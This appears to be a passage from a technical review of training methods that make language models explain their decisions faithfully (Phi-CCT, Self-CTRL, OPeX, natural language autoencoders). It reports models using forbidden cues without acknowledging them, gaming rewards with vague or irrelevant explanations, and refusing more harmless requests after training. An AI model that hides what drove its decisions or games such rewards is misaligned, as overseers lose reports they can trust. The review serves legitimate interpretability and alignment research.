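In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to decide whether Jordan wants to be helpful or to take credit. If the model switches from "helpful" to "take credit" when the researchers insert the word "secretly", its explanation earns the reward only if it mentions "secretly". If the model still chooses "helpful", its explanation earns the reward only if it leaves the word out.

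An older measure, the Counterfactual Test, considered only the cases in which the inserted word changed the decision, and counted how often the explanation mentioned that word. A model could get a perfect score by always copying the whole input into its explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) fixed this by including the other cases and correlating mention with the size of the shift in the model's probabilities. Siegel and colleagues simplified this to the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset, which they call Phi-CCT.

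Suppose that half of 200 insertions change the decision, and that the explanations mention them as follows.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the decision | 80 | 20 |
| Made no difference | 15 | 85 |

The explanations earn the reward in 165 of 200 cases, an average of 0.825. Phi-CCT multiplies the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

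(80 × 85 − 20 × 15) / √(100 × 100 × 95 × 105) ≈ 0.65.

If the model mentioned every insertion, the cells would be 100 and 0 in both rows, and the top of the fraction would be 100 × 0 − 0 × 100 = 0. The top would also be zero if the model never mentioned any. The bottom is zero too in both cases, and researchers count the result as zero. Both strategies earn an average reward of 0.5. Siegel and colleagues proved more generally that a model can't score above zero if its mentions are statistically independent of influence.

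This protection applies to Phi-CCT, but the reward also needs balanced data. If only 20 of the 200 insertions changed the decision, a model that never mentioned any insertion would earn 0.90 on average. The model in the table, with the same rates of mention, would earn 0.845, so training would favour never mentioning insertions. Cheah and colleagues therefore ensured that half of their insertions changed the decision.

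Balancing also makes the scores higher than they would be in ordinary use, because randomly inserted words rarely change a prediction. If 20 of 200 insertions were influential, the model in the table would have a Phi-CCT of 0.47 instead of 0.65, and only 16 of the 43 insertions it mentioned would have changed its prediction.

### Random words and other people's opinions

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and on questions about everyday social situations. In some training runs, they inserted a random word, usually an adverb or adjective, where the grammar allowed it. In others, they inserted someone's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

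The model decided before it wrote the explanation, and reinforcement learning with GRPO applied only to the explanation. The reward therefore gave the model no direct incentive to change its decisions. The table shows Phi-CCT on new questions from the training tasks and on two held-out tasks, StrategyQA and a test of common sense.

| Model | Inserted text | Before | After | Held-out tasks, before | Held-out tasks, after |
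|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

These are large gains on the training tasks. On balanced data, a score of 0.664 means that influence and mention agree about 83% of the time, if both kinds of error are equally common. What the models learned about opinions carried over to new tasks, especially for Qwen, but what they learned about random words hardly did.

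Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. Llama trained on opinions scored 0.178 on random words, up from 0.048, while Qwen did not improve. Llama trained on random words scored only 0.057 on opinions. In their text, Cheah and colleagues describe the Llama improvement as transfer from random words to opinions, the reverse of what their results table shows, and take it as a sign that the model learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. These scores are thin evidence for such a rule.

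Much of the success with opinions might come from a simpler rule, which is to mention the opinion whenever it matches the decision. The opinion always favours a wrong answer, so a model that ends up agreeing with it has probably been swayed. The explainer can see both the opinion and its own decision, so it could follow this rule without knowing what it would have answered without the opinion. No such shortcut exists for random words, which might be why those scores were lower. But the trained models probably learned more than this rule. In one printed example, both agreed with an opinion that hadn't changed their answer, and both correctly left it out. A comparison with the matching rule would show how much more they had learned.

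### Detecting influence without disclosing it

Cheah and colleagues also tried ordinary supervised training. They named the inserted text, asked the model whether it had changed the decision, and trained the model on the correct yes/no answers. For Qwen, the correlation between predicted and actual influence on new questions rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions. (The paper's text and table disagree about the figures for Llama.)

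But when these models had to explain their decisions, they did not mention the influences they had learned to detect. They often gave generic explanations or wrote that the word had not affected the decision. Cheah and colleagues conclude that supervised training teaches models to detect influences but not to disclose them, whereas reinforcement learning teaches both.

The difference makes sense because the yes/no question identifies the text to consider, while in an explanation the model has to mention that text unprompted, and the supervised training never included explanations. The result is still a useful warning, because a model could pass a test about a particular cue and yet omit that cue from its ordinary explanations.

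### What counts as a mention

Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models had exploited the reward by copying large parts of the prompt to make sure of a mention, or by writing less to avoid accidental mentions. They found no significant increase in the overlap between prompts and explanations when the model correctly mentioned an influence. Explanations did become shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the insertion. The researchers acknowledge that this may remove context that a human overseer needs.

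A larger weakness is that a program detects mentions by looking for the inserted word and its grammatical variants, without checking whether the explanation presents the word as a reason. In one example, Qwen switched its answer to agree with a colleague. After training, it argued for the new answer on other grounds and added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This explanation earned the full reward, although it reads as if Qwen had reached the answer independently and was endorsing the colleague's.

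In another example, inserting the odd word "tutorially" led Llama to answer that someone giving directions in a hurry would next make sure the directions were accurate. Its explanation after training was that the person would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation also earned the full reward, although it contradicts the model's answer. A reconstructor would probably have inferred the wrong decision from it.

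Word matching can also miss a relevant mention. When the word "educated" changed Qwen's answer about whether a scene contained "several educated people", the trained model explained that the text gave no information about anyone's "education level", but the program did not count this as a mention.

### When the labels are out of date

The influence labels came from each model before training. If training changes the model's decisions, an explanation may earn a reward for describing an influence that no longer exists. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much the decisions changed. They also say in one place that the final evaluation used the trained model's decisions and in another that it used the original model's, so it is unclear which model the improved explanations describe.

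Fixed labels may do less harm than this suggests. Guo and colleagues found that explanations can track a model's current behaviour even when the labels describe its earlier behaviour, provided the two behaviours stay close. When they copied internal activations from one input to another in their trained models, the effects on decisions and on explanations correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in a model trained without a penalty for changing its behaviour. This suggests that the explanations partly reused the computation behind the decisions. Cheah and colleagues did not run a comparable test.

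Even with current labels, a yes/no measure of influence is crude. An insertion that moves the probability of an answer from 51% to 49% can count as fully influential, while one that moves it from 99% to 55% counts as having no influence. Cheah and colleagues always used the model's most likely answer, which at least removes random variation between attempts.

When a model samples its answers, an answer that appears after a hint may not be due to the hint. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, calculated how much uncertainty this creates. If a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 30% without it, at least half of the hinted answers it gives with the hint must be due to the hint. If a monitor that reads the chain of thought reports the hint's influence in 60% of those answers, it could be catching anywhere from 20% to 100% of the ones the hint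 caused.

Fu and colleagues trained models to describe the role of inserted information, and the models' monitoring scores generally improved. But for Qwen3.5-4B on logic questions with suggested answers, one method raised the score based on the upper limit by 12.45 points and lowered the score based on the lower limit by 6.22. So whether a training method looks successful or harmful can depend on which answers the hint is assumed to have caused.

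### Reward models that see only the response

Developers commonly train language models with a reward model, which scores responses roughly as a person would. The reward model receives the prompt and the response, but no information about what drove the decision. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studied how this affects explanations.

In their "Math Book" test, Llama 3.1 8B solved algebra problems with a set of worked solutions in the prompt, including the solution to the problem at hand, but was instructed not to use them. In "BiasQA", it chose "he" or "she" for a sentence that mentioned a profession, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes. The reward models gave correct answers higher scores, but lowered the score if the response admitted using the forbidden solutions. A model could therefore score well by using the solutions without mentioning it.

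Ferreira and colleagues first used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of 16 responses. In BiasQA, the share of stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while acknowledgments rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. In Math Book, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and acknowledgments fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy rose even more when the relevant solution was missing from the prompt, from 56.4% to 78.6%. The reward model was therefore also selecting better mathematics, which makes the Math Book result weaker evidence of cheating.

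To give the reward model the missing information, the researchers ran the model again with the solution replaced or the profession changed to a neutral word. If the answer changed, they added a disclaimer to the original response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." In a stricter version, they added the disclaimer only if the original answer was correct or stereotypical and the new one was not.

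They then trained Llama on pairs of responses that the reward model had ranked best and worst. The table shows how often the model gave a correct or stereotypical answer that depended on the forbidden cue without acknowledging it.

| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Disclaimer if the answer changed | 28.3% | 10.7% |
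| Stricter disclaimer | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The ordinary reward model made explanations less faithful, and the disclaimers more than reversed this in BiasQA. In Math Book, only the stricter disclaimer helped, and only slightly. Across two reward models and two ways of generating answers, the disclaimers reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons. Adding the disclaimer to every response had little effect when the researchers picked the best of 16, so its wording alone doesn't explain the improvement.

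However, the disclaimers discouraged use of the cue more than they encouraged honesty about it. The researchers added them whether or not the response had already admitted using the cue, so a response that admitted it could lose reward just like one that hid it. When they picked the best of 16 responses in BiasQA, the stricter disclaimer cut stereotypical answers from 72.4% to 57.5%, but acknowledgments stayed at about 30%. Hidden stereotypes became less common mainly because the model gave fewer stereotypical answers. This is a good result, but it differs from that of Cheah and colleagues, whose reward does not depend on which influences a model follows.

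### Named causes and useful information

The moderation example shows how rewarding mention differs from rewarding reconstruction. Suppose the model leaves a threatening post up when it names nobody, but removes it when the researchers insert the name of a neighbour, Mrs Hill. The table compares four invented explanations of the removal.

| Explanation | Reward for mention | Reveals the removal? | Reveals that the post would stay up without the name? |
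|---|---|---|---|
| "Removed" | 0 | Yes | No |
| "I would otherwise have kept this" | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| "Mrs Hill has lived here for years" | 1 | No | No |
| "Threatens Mrs Hill, a named person" | 1 | Probably | Probably |

A reconstruction reward can reward an explanation that names no cause, such as "I would otherwise have kept this", as in the donut example from Counterfactual Simulation Training. That explanation would earn nothing if the reward were for mentioning the factor, but an irrelevant remark about Mrs Hill would still earn it. Having a judge check whether the explanation presents the name as a reason would fix this particular problem.

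A better judge would not help with causes that nobody thought to vary. Siegel and colleagues describe research on hiring, loans and university admissions that found models relying, without saying so, on gender, race and religion and on less obvious features such as the formality of the writing. Rewarding a model for mentioning teachers' opinions does not directly train it to disclose any of these. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that disclosure would spread to other factors by itself. Earlier research had found that reasoning models acknowledged planted cues 59% of the time, against 7% for other models. But when the paper compared a reasoning model with a conventional one built on the same base model, using realistic demographic and other factors, it found the same number of undisclosed biases in both.

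Changing one thing at a time can also miss a real cause. Suppose the post threatens Mrs Hill by name and gives her address, and the model would remove it for either reason. Taking out only the name or only the address doesn't change the decision. An explanation that gives both reasons would earn nothing in either test, while one that gives neither would earn the full reward in both.

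## Training a model to state the rules behind its decisions

A model that removes the post threatening Mrs Hill by name and giving her address can state both reasons in one general rule: "I remove posts that threaten a named person or publish a home address." Researchers can compare this rule with the model's decisions on posts that contain only a name, only an address, both or neither. Two systems from 2026 train models to write explanations that, like this one, cover a whole class of decisions.

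Without such training, a model's stated rule can be a poor guide to its behaviour. In *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B was asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination and stated that it would not respond to them, but it complied when a user wanted an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it scores each output separately and never compares a model's descriptions of itself with its behaviour elsewhere.

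### Changing the rule or changing the behaviour

Self-CTRL, short for self-consistency training with reinforcement learning, compares a model's stated rule with its response to a request. One prompt asks the model for its rule about a class of requests, and a separate prompt gives it a request from that class. The model doesn't see either answer while writing the other. The rule can't reveal one particular decision because the model doesn't know which request the rule will have to fit.

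A consistency score φ(e, y) is high when the rule *e* fits the response *y*, and the model is trained to raise the average score. *Explanation training* reinforces rules that fit the model's responses while keeping the responses roughly fixed, and *behaviour training* keeps the rules roughly fixed and reinforces responses that follow them. Suppose the moderation model's stated rule is "I remove all threats", but the model leaves up a post that threatens an unnamed neighbour. Explanation training would make the model more likely to state the rule as "I remove threats against named people", while behaviour training would make it more likely to remove the post.

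Pres and colleagues combine the two losses as

λ · L_behaviour + (1 − λ) · L_explanation,

so λ = 0 gives explanation training, λ = 1 gives behaviour training, and λ = 0.5 gives a mixture that changes both. To train the rules, a method like GRPO scores several candidate rules against the model's most likely response. To train the responses, it scores several candidate responses against the model's most likely rule.

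Earlier methods treated changes in behaviour as a side effect to limit. Hase and Potts, for example, trained their model on some of its own answers to keep those answers from changing. Behaviour training deliberately changes the answers to match the rule the model states, so a model can become consistent without learning anything about how it used to decide.

The score also doesn't depend on whether the rule is sensible. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The policy is bad, but an accurate statement of it would be a good explanation, because a reader would know exactly when the model refuses too much or too little.

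### Stating the bias of a coin

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. When a prompt asks for flips of a coin, the model writes a string of 100 heads and tails. When a prompt asks about the coin itself, the model writes a short Python function that returns the probability of heads. If the stated probability is *q* and the model's flips contain *h* heads and *t* tails, the score is

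φ = [h log q + t log(1 − q)] / (h + t).

This is the basic reconstruction reward, averaged over the flips, with a fixed formula as the reconstructor. Suppose the model writes HHTHHTHHHT, which has seven heads and three tails. The scores for stated probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 are

(7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3) / 10 ≈ −0.611

(7 ln 0.9 + 3 ln 0.1) / 10 ≈ −0.765.

Stating 0.5 would score −0.693, so a noncommittal answer scores higher than an overconfident one. Over many flips, the statement with the highest average score is the model's actual rate of heads. The explainer cannot communicate in code, because each number has only one meaning in the formula. However, the score does not depend on the order of the flips, so a model that always wrote seven heads followed by three tails would score as well as one whose flips looked random.

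Under this formula, if training could change the flips as well as the stated probability, the model could score close to the maximum of zero by writing only heads and stating a probability close to 1. Pres and colleagues used only explanation training here, and they added a penalty that kept the model's flips close to samples taken before reinforcement learning.

Before this stage, ordinary fine-tuning had shown the model flips of all 100 coins, but the stated probabilities of only 50. Reinforcement learning then used 40 of the other coins and left 10 for testing. Pres and colleagues measured accuracy with

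R² = 1 − Σ(stated − actual)² / Σ(actual − mean)²,

which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for a model that states the average probability for every coin. On the 40 training coins, R² against the model's own flips rose from −0.23 to 0.65. The original statements were therefore worse than repeating the average, although the model could already imitate the coins.

On the 10 held-out coins, Self-CTRL raised R² against the flips from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model trained directly on the true probabilities of the 40 training coins reached 0.62. When R² was measured against the true probabilities instead, Self-CTRL scored 0.63 and the comparison model 0.69. With only ten coins and one random seed, neither difference between the two models means much.

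Strikingly, a model can do this well on new coins without ever receiving a correct statement for the 40. This is probably because fine-tuning had already stored something about every coin, and the later training taught the model to use it when describing a coin as well as when flipping one. Direct supervision was still far better on the 40 coins themselves, where the comparison model scored 1.00 against the true probabilities and Self-CTRL scored 0.60. An R² of 0.64 also allows sizeable errors, typically about 0.15 for ten probabilities spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9.

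### Rules for refusing requests

No formula can determine whether a response fits a rule written in ordinary language. For their second experiment, Pres and colleagues used SpecEval, a dataset of requests that test whether models follow stated principles. They grouped the requests into ten categories, such as privacy, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on 756 requests from eight of the categories. For each category, the model had to state in two or three sentences what it would generate, what it would not, and under what conditions.

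The score, φ, was the average probability that eight judges gave to "yes" when asked whether the response followed the rule. The judges were the same Llama model with different instructions. Scores also rose on the two categories left out of training. A control model that learned to write rules it judged accurate, without any comparison with its responses, reached an average consistency of 0.42 on new requests from familiar categories, compared with 0.84 for explanation training.

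Two further tests used another company's model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an auditor. In one, Gemini read a rule and wrote some requests that the trained model should refuse under it and some that it should accept. *Refusal accuracy* is the share of the requests it should refuse that the model did refuse. In the other test, Gemini wrote 400 borderline requests in advance and predicted the model's response to each, with and without the rule. This gives the NSG, the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the explanations achieved.

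The table also covers harmful requests from the HarmBench set and ordinary harmless requests from real users. Attack success is the share of attempts that got the model to comply with a harmful request.

| Training | Refusal accuracy | NSG | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −0.09 | 15% | 1% or 3% |
| Explanation | 92% | 0.81 | Below 15% | 3% |
| Mixed | 91% | 0.66 | 3.5% | 7% |
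| Behaviour | 62% | −0.29 | 0.5% | 10% |

Explanation training produced the most predictive rules, while behaviour training produced the safest model. Mixed training kept most of both gains. The model accepted 99% of the requests that its rules allowed after explanation training, and 100% after mixed training.

One sentence in the paper implies that the original model refused 3% of harmless requests, but a later one gives the figure as 1%. The abstract says behaviour training improved safety without substantially increasing such refusals. That understates the increase, since the rate at least tripled, and a model that refuses one harmless request in ten would annoy many users. MMLU scores stayed within about two points of the original model's.

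### Why safer behaviour was harder to predict from the rules

The negative NSG for behaviour training is surprising because the training was meant to make the model follow its rules. Pres and colleagues point out that the model also became easier to predict without the rules. Gemini's accuracy without the rule rose from 73.0% for the original model to 78.5% after behaviour training, which left less for a rule to add. The model had probably moved towards the cautious behaviour that an outsider would expect anyway.

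That explains an NSG near zero but not one well below it. The published figures imply that the rules lowered Gemini's accuracy from 73.0% to about 70.6% for the original model, and from 78.5% to about 72.3% after behaviour training. So the rules became more misleading relative to what Gemini could predict alone. If they had still lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, the NSG would have been about −0.11. After explanation training, the rules raised Gemini's accuracy from 73.2% to about 95%.

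Pres and colleagues suggest two other causes. The original rules were vague, so training the model to satisfy them pushed it towards general caution rather than anything specific in them. The model may also have learned to satisfy its rules on the training requests but not on new ones.

A control experiment supports the first suggestion. Pres and colleagues trained another copy of the model to give responses it would endorse, without showing the judge any rule. This copy did slightly better on the test with auditor-written requests than the model trained to follow its stated rules. Much of the behaviour change that seems to come from following the explanation may therefore come from matching the judge's idea of a good response.

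### Accurate rules about other subjects

The rules that explanation training produced are less informative than an NSG of 0.81 suggests. In one test, a user asks the model to search university applications for signs of "cultural fit" and point out minority candidates who might struggle. The original model's rule was not to promote discrimination, but it offered to do the analysis, and the judges scored the pair 0. After explanation training, the model still asked for the personal statements, though it added a warning. Its new rule was not to give instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives or the addresses of public figures, but the judges scored this pair 1.

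The new rule is true, and it helps an observer infer that a model with such extreme prohibitions will probably accept a request about university applications. But it contains nothing about how the model weighs discrimination, which was the point of asking. All eight judges answered "yes", although their instructions were to answer "no" if the rule concerned a different subject from the request.

Rules of this kind could account for much of the gain in prediction. If the model accepts most borderline requests and Gemini predicts too many refusals, a short list of extreme prohibitions would help mainly by leading Gemini to predict acceptance more often. An observer given only the model's refusal rate might do nearly as well. Comparing predictions made from the rules with predictions made from the refusal rate alone would show how much the rules convey about *which* requests the model refuses.

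Such rules also make high refusal accuracy easier to achieve, because Gemini bases its requests on them. After explanation training, the model's privacy rule prohibited instructions for identity theft, and Gemini generated a request for instructions on obtaining someone's Social Security number from their name and date of birth. Most models trained for safety would refuse that request. After behaviour training, the rule prohibited specific identification numbers, and Gemini generated a request for a sample passport number for a made-up Canadian, which a model might reasonably provide.

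A model that stops promising what it doesn't do has become more honest, so part of the rise from 36% to 92% is a real improvement. But Pres and colleagues chose their training settings using a subset of this test, which may make the result look slightly better than it would on new data, a problem the NSG test doesn't have.

### Rules that fit everything

In early attempts, Llama often gave the same general rule, such as "be safe", for every kind of request. A model may actually follow such a rule, as it understands safety, but a reader can't tell from it whether the model will help with a spy novel or a critical school essay. Vagueness is the opposite of leakage, because a vague explanation sounds like a reason but is compatible with any decision.

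Rewarding prediction would discourage vagueness, but the judges were not predicting. The table compares two invented rules under two kinds of score, for a model that refuses half of the requests in a category. The specific rule matches the model's response 90% of the time, so a reader who knows this assigns a probability of 0.9 to the response the rule implies.

| Rule | Average for "Does the response follow the rule?" | Average log-probability of the response |
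|---|---|---|
| "I try to be safe" | 1.00 | −0.693 |
| "I refuse requests about named people" | 0.90 | −0.325 |

The first score favours the vague rule because almost any response can count as following it, while the second favours the specific rule because a reader given the vague one has only a 50% chance of reconstructing the decision. In the coin experiment the model could not be vague, since even a probability of 0.5 is a definite claim that flips can contradict.

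Pres and colleagues would have preferred to use a predictive score for refusals too. They had the judges estimate how likely a response was under a rule, but the estimates varied too little to guide training. It was also hard to stop the judges from assessing whether a response was good instead of whether the rule implied it. The method therefore asks the judges a weaker question, whether the response follows the rule. Pres and colleagues consider this the method's biggest limitation and expect larger judges to do better.

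The weakness shows up in the mixed setting. A user whose family couldn't agree on holiday plans asked the model to decide for them and to write a message forbidding further objections. The trained model's rule for such requests prohibited graphic descriptions of harm, sexual material and commands to break the law, and allowed neutral or hypothetical analysis. The model refused, and the judges gave the pair a score of 1. The refusal didn't break any of those prohibitions, but anyone who had read the rule would have expected the model to help.

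### Making the rules say something

Pres and colleagues tried to reduce vagueness partly by changing what they asked for. The principles in SpecEval range from "minimizing harm" to narrow ones about self-harm, and many overlap, so one bland rule could serve for all of them. They sorted the requests into ten distinct categories, so that a single answer was less likely to suit them all. They also asked what the model would refuse, what it would provide and when, which gave the judges specific claims to check.

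The eight judges were another defence. Four were each told to favour one ethical view: utilitarianism (overall well-being), deontology (duties and rights), virtue ethics or the ethics of care. The other four were each told to reject one of these views. A loose rule such as "be safe" should divide the judges, because each can interpret it differently, while a precise rule should get the same verdict from all of them. The score is about 0.63 if five of the eight find that a response satisfies the loose rule, and 1 if all eight find that it satisfies a precise one.

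This works only if the judges disagree. The score is their average, so a bland rule that all eight accept still gets the maximum. One small model given eight sets of instructions may also produce less varied judgments than eight different judges would. All eight judges accepted the rule about explosives and suicide.

Refusing every request and stating a rule to that effect would be perfectly consistent as well. When training changed the model's behaviour, Pres and colleagues therefore added a reward from another judge for engaging with the request unless the rule called for a refusal. The total was

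r = r_jury + 0.4 · r_engage.

An unnecessary refusal that the jury fully accepts earns a reward of 1. A helpful response earns 1.4 if the jury fully accepts it, but only 0.4 if it clearly breaks the rule. If a refusal is sure to satisfy the jury, a helpful response earns more only when its jury score is above 0.6. A model that is unsure whether its response will satisfy a vague rule may do better to refuse, which might be one reason refusals of harmless requests increased. Pres and colleagues also kept training the model on ordinary instructions to discourage it from refusing everything.

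All of these measures need both requests that the model refuses and requests it accepts. When Pres and colleagues applied the same method to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the model accepted most of the training requests and the jury was nearly unanimous even before training. If a model accepts all of 100 requests, "I help unless it would be unsafe" and "I help unless someone asks how to build a weapon" both fit every response, so the score does not favor the second.

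Qwen's consistency scores still rose to about 0.8, much like Llama's, but its rules barely improved Gemini's predictions. Gemini could identify requests that Qwen would accept, but it still predicted refusals poorly. Mixed and behaviour training did make Qwen safer on HarmBench. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests close to the line between acceptance and refusal, but left testing this to later work.

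The same problem affects rare behaviour in any model. If training includes no examples of an unusual way to get past a model's safeguards, a rule can be wrong about that method without losing reward. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour training may also discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

The model's behaviour keeps changing during mixed training, so it can be unclear which version of the model the rules describe. Self-CTRL avoids outdated labels by scoring each rule against the current model's response. Labels may not need to be fully current, though, because the models that Guo and colleagues trained often described their own current behaviour best even when the labels came from similarly behaving models in other families.

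### Recoverability and simulatability

Self-CTRL trains a model to describe itself, but an explainer can also describe a separate model. Researchers have long built such explanations to predict the model's outputs. Mayne and colleagues point to LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), two widely used methods that explain a prediction by weighting the input's features to fit the model's outputs. Both treat a prediction as a sum of the features' separate contributions, whereas a sentence can describe an exception or a combination of features. *MaNtLE* (2023) introduced a language model that inspects a classifier's predictions and describes its behaviour in words. Its explanations were more faithful than LIME's in simulation studies and human evaluations.

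*MaNtLE* relied on training over many tasks. *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, ICML 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to reward explanations for being predictive. It trains an 8-billion-parameter explainer, OPeX, with GRPO on two measures. Recoverability is how well an explanation recovers the model's predictions on examples already seen. Simulatability, as the paper uses the term, is how well the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on unseen inputs.

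In an invented example, an explainer has to account for ten decisions by a classifier that approves or declines loans. "Approves people who earn over £30,000" fits nine of them. The exception is a woman from Leeds who earns less but got a loan. Adding "or who live in Leeds" makes the explanation fit all ten, so its recoverability rises from 0.9 to 1. But if the classifier ignores where people live, the addition will lead to wrong predictions about new applicants from Leeds with low incomes, and simulatability will fall.

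Recoverability is close to the basic reconstruction reward, but applied to several decisions at once. It is open to the same kind of leakage, since an explanation that listed every seen example with its prediction would have perfect recoverability and no value for new cases. Including simulatability in the reward discourages such lists.

On tabular and text tasks, OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and about 0.85 on simulatability. It outperformed much larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, as well as *MaNtLE* and explanations written by people. If both figures are accuracies, the explanations fail on about one in a hundred seen examples and about one in seven new inputs. Recoverability alone would therefore greatly overstate how well they describe the model.

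The gap doesn't prove that the explanations contain exceptions like the one about Leeds. Any limited set of examples fits several rules, and an explainer can choose a reasonable one that is wrong. A short description may also be too simple to capture the classifier's behavior, or too ambiguous for a reader to apply to an unfamiliar case.

How impressive 0.85 is depends on what a reader could predict without the explanation. Poché and colleagues found that the class names alone can be enough for many correct predictions. An explanation that raises a reader's score to 0.85 achieves 40% of the possible gain if the reader would have scored 0.75 without it, and 70% if the reader would have scored 0.5.

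Comparing the explanations with others is therefore more informative than looking at the score alone, and Malladi and Srivastava also made such a comparison with people. In their user studies, OPeX's explanations improved people's classification accuracy by 15% over competent baselines. This is more encouraging than the tiny gain people got from ordinary explanations of StrategyQA answers, although the tasks were different. Those explanations each accounted for one answer and were not trained to be predictive, while OPeX's had to work for cases the explainer had not seen.

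## Explaining internal activations by reconstructing them

An explanation can predict a classifier's outputs without describing how the classifier computes them. Some researchers therefore train models to describe intermediate results of the computation. When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces an activation, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The explainer describes one of these lists in English, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the list from the description.

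A single word is enough to reveal a yes/no decision but not the thousands of numbers in an activation. The description therefore has to contain much more information than earlier rewards required, although it does not have to be true.

### Neuron explanations scored by simulation

In an earlier method, published in 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model explain individual neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. A neuron's activation is a single number that changes from word to word. The explainer read passages that strongly activated the neuron and described what they had in common. A second model then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each word of other passages, and the description's score depended on how well the predictions matched the real values.

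Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "hurricane" and "flood" but not to "picnic" or "sunny". The descriptions "words about bad weather" and "words about disasters" both predict this pattern. Passages about earthquakes or drizzle would show which is right, but a test without such passages would score the two equally. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the OpenAI researchers acknowledged their score could not distinguish what a neuron responds to from something correlated with it.

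### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turned reconstruction into a training reward and applied it to whole activations. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is English text. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

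The explainer, which Anthropic calls the *activation verbalizer*, is a copy of the model under study. It receives a prompt to describe an activation, with the activation itself in place of one word. The reconstructor is a second copy that keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description and outputs a list of numbers the same length as the activation. Neither copy receives the text that the original model was reading.

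Let *h* be the activation, rescaled to have length 1, *z* the description, and AR(z) the reconstructor's output. The basic reward is

−‖h − AR(z)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the real and reconstructed numbers, with its sign reversed. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning from several descriptions of each activation. At every step, the reconstructor also trains on the new descriptions, so the two models learn together. Joint training of this kind is what allowed earlier explainers to develop codes based on punctuation marks.

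### Fraction of variance explained

Researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor outputs (0.7, 0.3) for the first and (0.3, 0.7) for the second, each squared error is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions and always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

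Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6) reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. So the descriptions carry a lot of information about the activations, but FVE doesn't show what that information is. For example, if the current word accounted for 60% of an activation's variance, the topic for 9%, and the model's suspicion that it is being tested for 1%, a description of the word and topic would score 0.69, and adding the suspicion would raise the score only to 0.70.

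In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, so a verbalizer could score fairly well by quoting the end of the text. One of their variants, which received 12 neighbouring activations, wrote descriptions that copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

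### What keeps the descriptions readable

The reward does not require the descriptions to be in English. In some early runs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the text degenerate into garble while the FVE rose. They prevented this with a *warm start*, a period of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote summaries listing the features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

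Claude guessed what might be going on inside another model from the text that model was given, without seeing its activations, so the verbalizer begins by imitating those guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving away from its state at the end of the warm start. Bazzani and Mossing gave this penalty a weight of 0.01. By the formula in the opening section, a description that scores one standard deviation better than another can overcome odds of about exp(1/0.01), or 10⁴³, against it. The penalty still discourages long garble, because 150 tokens that are each a hundred times less likely than ordinary English would have odds of 10³⁰⁰ against them.

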